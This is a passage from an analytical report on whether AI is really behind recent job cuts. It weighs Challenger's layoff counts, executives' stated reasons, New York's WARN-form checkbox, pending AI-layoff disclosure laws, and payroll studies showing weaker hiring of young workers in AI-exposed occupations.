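The March figures come from Trading Economics and the May figures from CME Group (2026). The rows that cover several months were calculated by subtraction from Challenger's running totals.

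The share of job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell from 40% in May to 3% in October, then rose to 28% in November. Employers had cited AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) and 121,401 by the end of October. August through October added only about 8,700, and November alone added more than twice as many. AI's usefulness can't have disappeared in August and returned in November, so something other than the technology must be causing these swings.

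A few large announcements probably account for most of the movement. Block's cut of more than 4,000 jobs on 26 February would make up a third of the January–February total if Challenger counted all of it under AI. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI, according to Human Resources Director. The insurer Allstate also cited AI.

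Challenger's totals by industry and state suggest how much these two companies mattered:

- Consumer products companies announced about 14,500 more cuts than in November 2025. Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced about 14,400 more.
- Insurers announced about 5,100 more cuts than a year earlier, and so did employers in Illinois, where Allstate is based.

The simplest explanation for November's AI total is that Challenger attributed to AI all of the roughly 14,000 cuts at Procter & Gamble and 5,000 at Allstate. Those two companies would then account for about nine-tenths of the total, leaving about 2,000 cuts in the rest of the country, not far from October's 1,265. This is an inference, and it would be wrong if Challenger divided cuts with several stated causes between categories.

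Procter & Gamble's plan also runs for about four years. Spread evenly, 14,000 cuts would come to roughly 300 a month, but Challenger counts them all in the month of the announcement. Most of the cuts would be anticipatory, since the company can't yet know what AI will do in its factories and warehouses in 2030.

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI also swung widely in 2025. Employers cited AI for 31,309 cuts in October, more than half of the AI-attributed total for the first eleven months, and for only 6,280 in November, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Fortune (2025) warned at the time that the series was volatile. A yearly total is more useful than a monthly one, but it still depends on how a few dozen large employers choose to describe their plans.

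LinkedIn announced its cuts in May, the month when AI's share was highest, but Challenger may not have counted them under AI. Shapero mentioned profit, agile teams and infrastructure in his memo, so someone sorting cuts by stated reason would probably file LinkedIn's under restructuring or cost-cutting. Srinivasan did mention AI in the memo to his own staff, so someone else might have classified them differently. The choice would hardly have changed the total, since even 875 jobs are only 2% of the 38,579, but it shows that the count can miss cuts in which AI played a part, as well as include cuts in which it played none.

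### Does an AI explanation please investors?

Hoffman's argument depends on executives gaining something when they blame AI. The jump in Block's share price seems to support his argument, because it came after Dorsey announced in February that the company could do without nearly half of its staff because of AI.

Investors had other reasons to buy, however, including Block's growing gross profit and the $800 million to $900 million a year it expected to save. If a quarter of the saving goes to tax and investors pay $15 for each dollar of lasting yearly profit, the saving alone would make Block worth about $9.6 billion more, even if Dorsey had blamed overhiring. The AI explanation accounts for only what the shares gained beyond the value of the savings and the good results.

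Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave a detailed AI explanation for his job cuts in May, but MarketWatch's report of a "big comeback" in the company's shares after the third-quarter results implies that they had fallen earlier in the year. The comeback followed strong sales, so it isn't evidence for the AI explanation either.

A proper test would compare many companies that cut a similar share of their staff, some of which blamed AI and some of which didn't. It would subtract each day's overall market movement from the change in each company's share price, and exclude companies that published financial results at the same time. Excluding them would remove many of the best-known cases, because executives like to announce layoffs alongside results.

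The temptation is also weaker at LinkedIn than at Block. LinkedIn has no shares of its own, and a saving of perhaps $260 million a year is too small to affect Microsoft's share price. If Shapero wanted to impress anyone with the cuts, it was presumably his superiors at Microsoft, who could ask him for the real reason.

### What Gartner's survey can and cannot show

Executives may also cut jobs to make their AI spending look successful. "Many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns," said Helen Poitevin, an analyst at Gartner (2026), when the consultancy released its survey of 350 executives. Such cuts are hard to classify. AI isn't doing the work, and the company may not expect it to, but the layoff wouldn't have happened without an AI budget to justify. An executive who blames AI is therefore partly right, but would rather not explain the full reason.

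The survey's main finding was that companies cut staff at nearly the same rate whether or not they were benefiting from AI. This counts against Dorsey's claim, but the survey's design limits what anyone can conclude from it.

Gartner included only large companies that were already testing or using AI agents, "intelligent automation" or other autonomous technologies. It had no comparison group of companies without them. Large companies cut some jobs in most years, so it might be normal for 80% to report reductions. The technologies also included robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules for tasks such as copying data from one program to another. Companies were using it long before ChatGPT.

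The rate is probably the share of companies that made any cut, so it doesn't measure how deep the cuts were. Suppose eight in ten companies with strong returns from AI cut 10% of their staff, while eight in ten with weak returns cut 1%. The rates would be the same, but the companies where AI worked well would have cut ten times as deeply. Poitevin told Angelo that the reductions looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts", which makes such a large difference less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

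The executives answered the survey in the third quarter of 2025, before the cuts at Block, Coinbase, Cloudflare and LinkedIn. They also answered before December 2025, when, by Andreessen's account, AI became good enough to do some of those jobs. The survey is decent evidence that many large companies were cutting staff in 2025 without good results from AI, so an executive who said that year that AI had made jobs unnecessary deserved some suspicion. The survey is out of date for layoffs in late 2026 and would need to be repeated.

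### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

People other than investors also hear a company's explanation. Employees who learn that AI replaced their colleagues may expect to be replaced next, and customers and politicians may object.

In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. Machine learning, for example, let salespeople write proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024). The two statements are compatible only if "replacing" means that software does someone's entire job. If salespeople no longer need to ask pricing experts, UPS needs fewer pricing experts, and most people would call that replacement.

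In an interview quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a company that sells layoff-management software, saw "real reputational risk in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI". Hoffman's account omits this risk. Whether it outweighs the benefit of citing AI probably depends on the business. Block sells technology and wanted to appear ahead of its rivals, whereas a hospital or a school would gain little by announcing that it had automated its staff.

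Some companies admit in little-read reports that AI has led to job cuts. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, wrote in its latest annual report that its use of AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Its workforce had shrunk by about 21,000 in a year. Shareholders can sue over false statements in an annual report, so this is better evidence than a remark on a podcast. But Oracle's statement would be true whether AI accounted for 50 of the lost jobs or 20,000, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

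Surveys avoid part of the problem because a manager gains little by making the company look good in an answer that won't appear under its name. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked businesses in its region about AI in August 2025. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, reported that AI use had risen notably but that very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. More firms expected to do so later.

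A customer service company that blames AI for layoffs is more believable than a company that blames AI after dismissing its events team. In a survey of 321 service and support leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. That figure doesn't separate actual layoffs from planned ones, and 85% of the leaders were also giving their human agents wider responsibilities. Even so, it fits Hoffman's expectation that AI would displace people in customer service first.

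### New York's unticked boxes

In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox to the form employers use to give notice of mass layoffs. Employers must tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. By early 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of the employers had blamed AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*.

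Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan treats New York's filings as evidence of AI washing. He thinks the idea that AI is replacing software engineers is based on companies' public excuses, and that the filings count against it. If companies tell the press that AI is replacing workers but leave that claim off a government form, it was probably false.

How much the empty boxes prove depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose every employer answers honestly and that AI contributed to the layoffs at a share *p* of them. If the employers are independent of one another, the chance that none of the 162 ticks the box is (1 − *p*) to the power of 162:

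| Share of employers where AI contributed | Chance that none of 162 ticks the box |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.02% |

If employers answered honestly, the share of them cutting jobs because of AI therefore can't be as high as 5%, and even 2% is doubtful, but 1% is plausible. In Challenger's count, AI accounted for 5% of announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, but that is a share of jobs, not employers. A few very large employers can account for 5% of the jobs cut while making up far less than 1% of employers, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

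The assumption that companies will answer honestly is weaker. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state changed the form without changing the underlying law. Employers may not know whether they have to answer, whether their AI counts as "automation", or whether the question covers a contributing factor or only the sole cause. A company's lawyer could find a defensible reason to leave the box empty in almost any case, and companies have a motive to do so because ticking it invites a follow-up question and probably a newspaper story.

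Before the form changed, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had raised the possibility that employers would be reluctant to admit that AI was a cause. The empty boxes support Narayanan only modestly, because an employer would have reason to leave the box empty whether or not AI was involved. They would be more persuasive if the state had audited a few of the notices. A ticked box would be much stronger evidence of AI's role, since the employer would be admitting something it had reason to hide.

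### New rules on disclosure

Other lawmakers have copied New York's idea or are trying to.

| Measure | What employers would have to disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Whether layoffs relate to their use of AI or another technological change | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Extra information when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff | Signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
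| New York's AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on their workforce and business practices, every year | Both houses passed it in June 2026; its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign in late August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, reported to the Department of Labor | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and in the House in June 2026 |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Introduced in December 2025; a Senate subcommittee discussed it in July 2026 |

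California's law, SB 951, matters most for LinkedIn. When the company filed its notices in May 2026, the state didn't ask for a reason. SB 951 adds that question but leaves the size thresholds, the 60 days' notice and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) explains that the state will also have to publish a quarterly summary of AI-related displacement. The new rule presumably won't cover LinkedIn's December notices, even if the jobs do end in July 2027, because the company filed them long before the rule takes effect.

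What each rule can reveal depends on its wording. Connecticut asks whether the layoffs are "related to" the use of AI, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2026), and National Law Review takes this to include AI as a contributing factor. California's law is narrower and applies when AI causes the layoff.

Marlow Software, the invented company that cut 1,000 jobs for four reasons, would have to answer yes in Connecticut because a chatbot had taken over the work of 150 support staff. A reader who saw only that answer might blame AI for all 1,000 cuts. In California, Marlow would have to decide whether AI had caused only those 150 cuts or also the cuts to 200 junior engineers whose work it was expected to do next year. The 250 people whose pay went to data centres might not be counted in either state, since paying for a data centre isn't obviously a use of AI. A company that made only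 funding cuts, as Zuckerberg described Meta's, could truthfully answer no in both states, though Challenger would probably count all its cuts under AI.

New York's annual reports could reveal more than a box on a layoff form. They would cover AI's effect on hiring at businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). A company that stops recruiting graduates because AI does their work doesn't have to file a layoff notice, so the existing form misses the change. The sponsors urge the governor to sign the bill in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

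Congress has moved more slowly, and none of the federal reporting requirements had become law by early December. Members introduced six bills on AI's labour-market effects between March 2025 and March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026). The Clarity Act's reporting requirement would apply to major companies and federal agencies, and the Department of Labor would compile their answers into a public report, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The Senate referred the bill to committee the day its sponsors introduced it.

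A legal duty to report would make it riskier for a company to tell investors one thing and the government another. But it wouldn't define "AI-related", and an executive who honestly misjudges the cause would still report it wrongly. At the July hearing on the PREPARE Act, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked senators to set standard definitions, so that "we compare apples to apples". Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed linking businesses' survey answers to data on their actual hiring and wages, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported. Researchers could then check whether companies that say AI has replaced workers employ fewer people in those jobs than similar companies that don't use it.

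## What labour-market data show about AI and technology jobs

Labour economists can look for an effect of AI on jobs without relying on employers' explanations for job cuts. They use payroll records or household surveys to see which occupations are growing or shrinking, then check whether the shrinking ones are those whose work AI can do.

To estimate AI's effect on employment, researchers need a measure of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. They usually break an occupation into tasks, rate each task and combine the ratings. Bookkeepers score high and cleaners low. The researchers then compare how employment in high- and low-exposure occupations changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, doesn't change the difference between them.

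Many things affect the two groups differently, so researchers also adjust for other differences between occupations and companies. The most useful adjustment here is to compare people within the same company in the same month. If a company that overhired dismisses a tenth of its staff in every occupation, the numbers of bookkeepers and cleaners fall by the same proportion, so the layoff doesn't look like an effect of AI.

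### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this method to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The three Stanford economists followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

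The economists found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The economists therefore put young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

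Nearly half of the gap is growth that exposed occupations missed, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap has widened, but by less than the headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the study led with declines of 13% and then 16%, adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% figure has no such adjustment, and the unadjusted figure for July 2025 is 15%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates still show a decline but have become more sensitive to how the economists set up the calculation. This is a weakness because comparing people within a firm is the best way to separate the effects of AI from those of overhiring.

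Their best evidence that AI is a cause comes from data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Anthropic classifies these uses by whether a person hands a task over to the AI or works with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common, but showed no similar pattern where people mostly worked with the AI. There is no obvious reason why overhiring or high interest rates would produce that difference. However, the data come from users of one company's products, who may not work like everyone else.

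### Rival explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one rival explanation at a time. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Employment growth relative to the least exposed occupations | Range |
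|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower | 25 to 11 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower | 26 to 10 points lower |
| Working from home | 15 points lower | 24 to 6 points lower |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points lower | 19 points lower to 1 point higher |
| All three | 8 points lower | 19 points lower to 3 points higher |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, while education could explain about half. It is hard to say whether AI caused that half. Among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35% college graduates, so adjusting for education comes close to adjusting for exposure itself. The adjustment hides part of AI's effect if AI is good at exactly what people learn at college. But if the pandemic left graduates worse prepared for work, an estimate without the adjustment would wrongly attribute the resulting harm to AI.

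The study also bears on Hoffman's explanation. The result for young workers barely changed when the economists left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. So neither the technology industry's correction of its overhiring nor the tax change that made software developers more expensive can fully explain the result.

Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. They were back where they had started by late 2022, and the economists argue that a mere correction would have stopped there. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, since office workers were probably ahead in mid-2020 mainly because lockdowns had put other people out of work. Most of the hiring spree that Hoffman had in mind came later, and companies could still have been correcting it in 2023.

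ADP's clients may also not be typical employers. The US Census Bureau's large household survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, which matter little for LinkedIn.

### The mix of occupations

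The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, looked more broadly at whether the share of Americans in each occupation has shifted since ChatGPT appeared. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. The Lab's researchers found that the labour market was largely stable over the first 33 months, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

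The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear evidence that changes in the occupational mix had followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This finding and the Stanford study's can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them had exposed jobs in November 2022. If 11% of those jobs disappear, the loss is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6% of all jobs. Ordinary movement between occupations could easily hide a loss that small. The occupational mix also doesn't change when a company hires a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old.

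The Yale result is therefore good evidence that AI had not replaced office workers on a large scale by autumn 2026. It can't rule out that AI harmed workers in one age group or caused cuts at a few dozen technology companies.

### Are new graduates out of work?

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree, two groups who should be less vulnerable. Such a rise might be expected if employers had stopped hiring beginners. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers.

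The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some sign of higher unemployment where remote work was more available, which fits one of Hoffman's explanations for graduates' difficulties.

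However, a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), which compares graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI, estimates that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The findings may conflict largely because they cover different groups. If a fifth of graduates had highly exposed majors, a 5-point loss among them would be only a 1-point loss among all graduates, which a household survey could easily miss. The earnings result also reflects a loss that unemployment figures can't show, such as when a software graduate takes a job in a shop instead of the work she trained for.

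### Companies that use AI

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a given employer uses it. A more direct test is to compare companies that have adopted AI with those that haven't.

According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy PwC found that companies making heavy use of AI were adding employees faster than the least exposed companies, though beginners seemed to make up a smaller share of the new staff. This growth counts against the simple view that companies need fewer people once they buy AI. It is consistent with Cloudflare's plan to keep hiring engineers after dismissing its "measurers".

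It doesn't show that AI creates jobs, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention several problems with studies of adopters, and each could mislead in a different way:

- **Growth may come first.** A company with rising sales has money for both AI and new staff.
- **Adoption is hard to measure.** Employees may use chatbots at a company that has never bought one.
- **Companies act on expectations.** One that plans to buy AI next year may stop hiring now, while a researcher still counts it as a non-adopter.
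- **Competitors affect each other.** If an adopter takes customers from a rival, it may gain 50 employees while the rival loses 80. The adopter looks like evidence that AI adds jobs, although the two together have 30 fewer.

Firms that don't use AI are also becoming less common. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 Dallas Fed survey said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. The remaining third may differ from the others in so many ways that comparing the two groups reveals little about AI.

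### Why hiring can fall before layoffs rise

A company that needs fewer people because of AI may prefer not to replace those who leave. That way it pays no severance, files no WARN notice and doesn't frighten the employees it wants to keep. If the AI works less well than expected, managers can start recruiting again, which is easier than rehiring people they have dismissed.

A support team of 100 people might lose 15 a year to other jobs and retirement. If a chatbot takes over a tenth of the work, the manager needs only 90 people and can reach that number within a year by hiring five replacements instead of 15. AI has then removed ten jobs without anyone being laid off. The people affected are the ten applicants who would otherwise have been hired, and they never learn that those vacancies would have existed.

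The payroll data fit this account. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have fallen across age groups. Among young people, departures fell at least as much in jobs highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed jobs, so the gap came from hiring rather than a wave of dismissals.

Young people would feel such a change first because they depend most on new hiring. Their work may also be easier to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. AI is trained on text, so it may replace much of what new graduates offer while making experienced colleagues more productive. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but that pattern fades once the economists adjust for education.

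If AI is reducing hiring, layoff counts would miss nearly all of the effect. Layoffs.fyi and WARN notices record dismissals, and Challenger can count an abandoned hiring plan only if the employer announces it. AI could therefore have a large effect on hiring even in a month when employers barely mention it.

The same evidence makes it harder to blame AI for LinkedIn's cuts. LinkedIn dismissed existing employees, but in the payroll data AI exposure is associated with fewer hires, not more departures. One exception comes from California, where LinkedIn made most of its known cuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hyman and colleagues (2026) studied unemployment insurance claims there and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees. However, a statewide finding can't show why one employer cut jobs.

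### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated a much larger hiring shortfall. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 path. The researchers wrote that companies had never hired the missing 1.5 million workers, rather than laying them off.

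The number depends heavily on the path. Nobody can observe the 33.4 million jobs, which are what you get by continuing an old trend for roughly seven more years. Small changes to the yearly growth rate add up over that time:

| Assumed growth after 2019 | Expected jobs | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points a year faster than the 2005–19 path | 33.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Same as the 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
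| 0.2 points a year slower | 32.9 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.4 points a year slower | 32.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 0.65 points a year slower | 31.9 million | None |

Growth could have slowed that much without AI, because more people retire as the population ages and companies may have moved office work abroad. The size of the shortfall also depends on the trend's starting year. A trend that starts in 2010, just after a deep recession, would probably rise more steeply than one that starts in 2005, which would make the shortfall look bigger.

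The same analysis shows that white-collar employment has also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 jobs (roughly 2%) since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. A general slump would not produce that contrast, so something is holding back office work in particular. It could be AI, but April 2023 also came at the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and employment measured from near a peak will show a fall. The researchers name the end of that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes.

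In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job postings that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share was almost unchanged. This pattern is more consistent with AI as the cause than with interest rates, but the difference is fairly small. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, they would now make up about 18.4% to 19.4%.

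The latest monthly figures are a little more encouraging. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. These are fields where AI could do much of the work. But the hiring rate didn't change. AI also makes postings easy to write, so companies may advertise more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill.

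### What LinkedIn sees

LinkedIn has its own data on hiring, because people use it to look for jobs and list their new ones. Its more than 1.3 billion members submit around 9,000 job applications a minute.

In June 2026, a month after the layoffs, a LinkedIn executive blamed job losses on an economic slump, not AI (Shehadi and Carey, 2026: *Economic slump, not AI, is the real job killer, says LinkedIn executive*). The report was about the United Kingdom, where new job opportunities were at their lowest in years. The explanation does not fit the United States well, because unemployment there was low and revenue at the large technology companies was growing fast.

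Shapero was more careful in November, when he told Fortune, "It is a frozen job market," and agreed that this made things harder for people early in their careers (Royle (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is ‘frozen’*). He thought young applicants might have one advantage, since employers tend to believe that young people know how to use AI. Royle wrote that AI was wiping out entry-level jobs, but Shapero did not blame AI in the remarks she quoted.

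"Frozen" fairly describes the American labour market. In October, employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% and dismissed people at a rate of 1%, close to the lowest on record, and fewer workers were quitting. These figures don't show why the market is frozen, because employers would freeze hiring whether they were waiting to see what AI can do or worried about the economy.

LinkedIn sells AI hiring agents to recruiters, and its owner, Microsoft, sells AI widely, so LinkedIn has a reason to blame the economy rather than AI. But it also earns money when companies recruit, and its chief executive, Shapero, has no obvious reason to tell them that the market has frozen. His description of the market is therefore more believable than his colleague's claim that the economy is the cause.

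LinkedIn profiles also have limits as evidence. Members write their own, and someone who has lost a job may leave it listed as current for months. Office workers are probably more likely than builders or cooks to have a profile. A fall in the number of members starting new jobs shows that hiring has slowed, but not why.

The choice of data can change the result. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak hiring of young people. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline in young people's share of new hires.

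A general hiring freeze could also produce part of the Stanford result without any AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. When all employers stop hiring, the number of 23-year-old analysts falls quickly because few new ones arrive, while many 23-year-old warehouse workers have had their jobs since they were 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. This is a good answer, although the younger group is small and its numbers are volatile. The freeze is unlikely to explain the whole gap.
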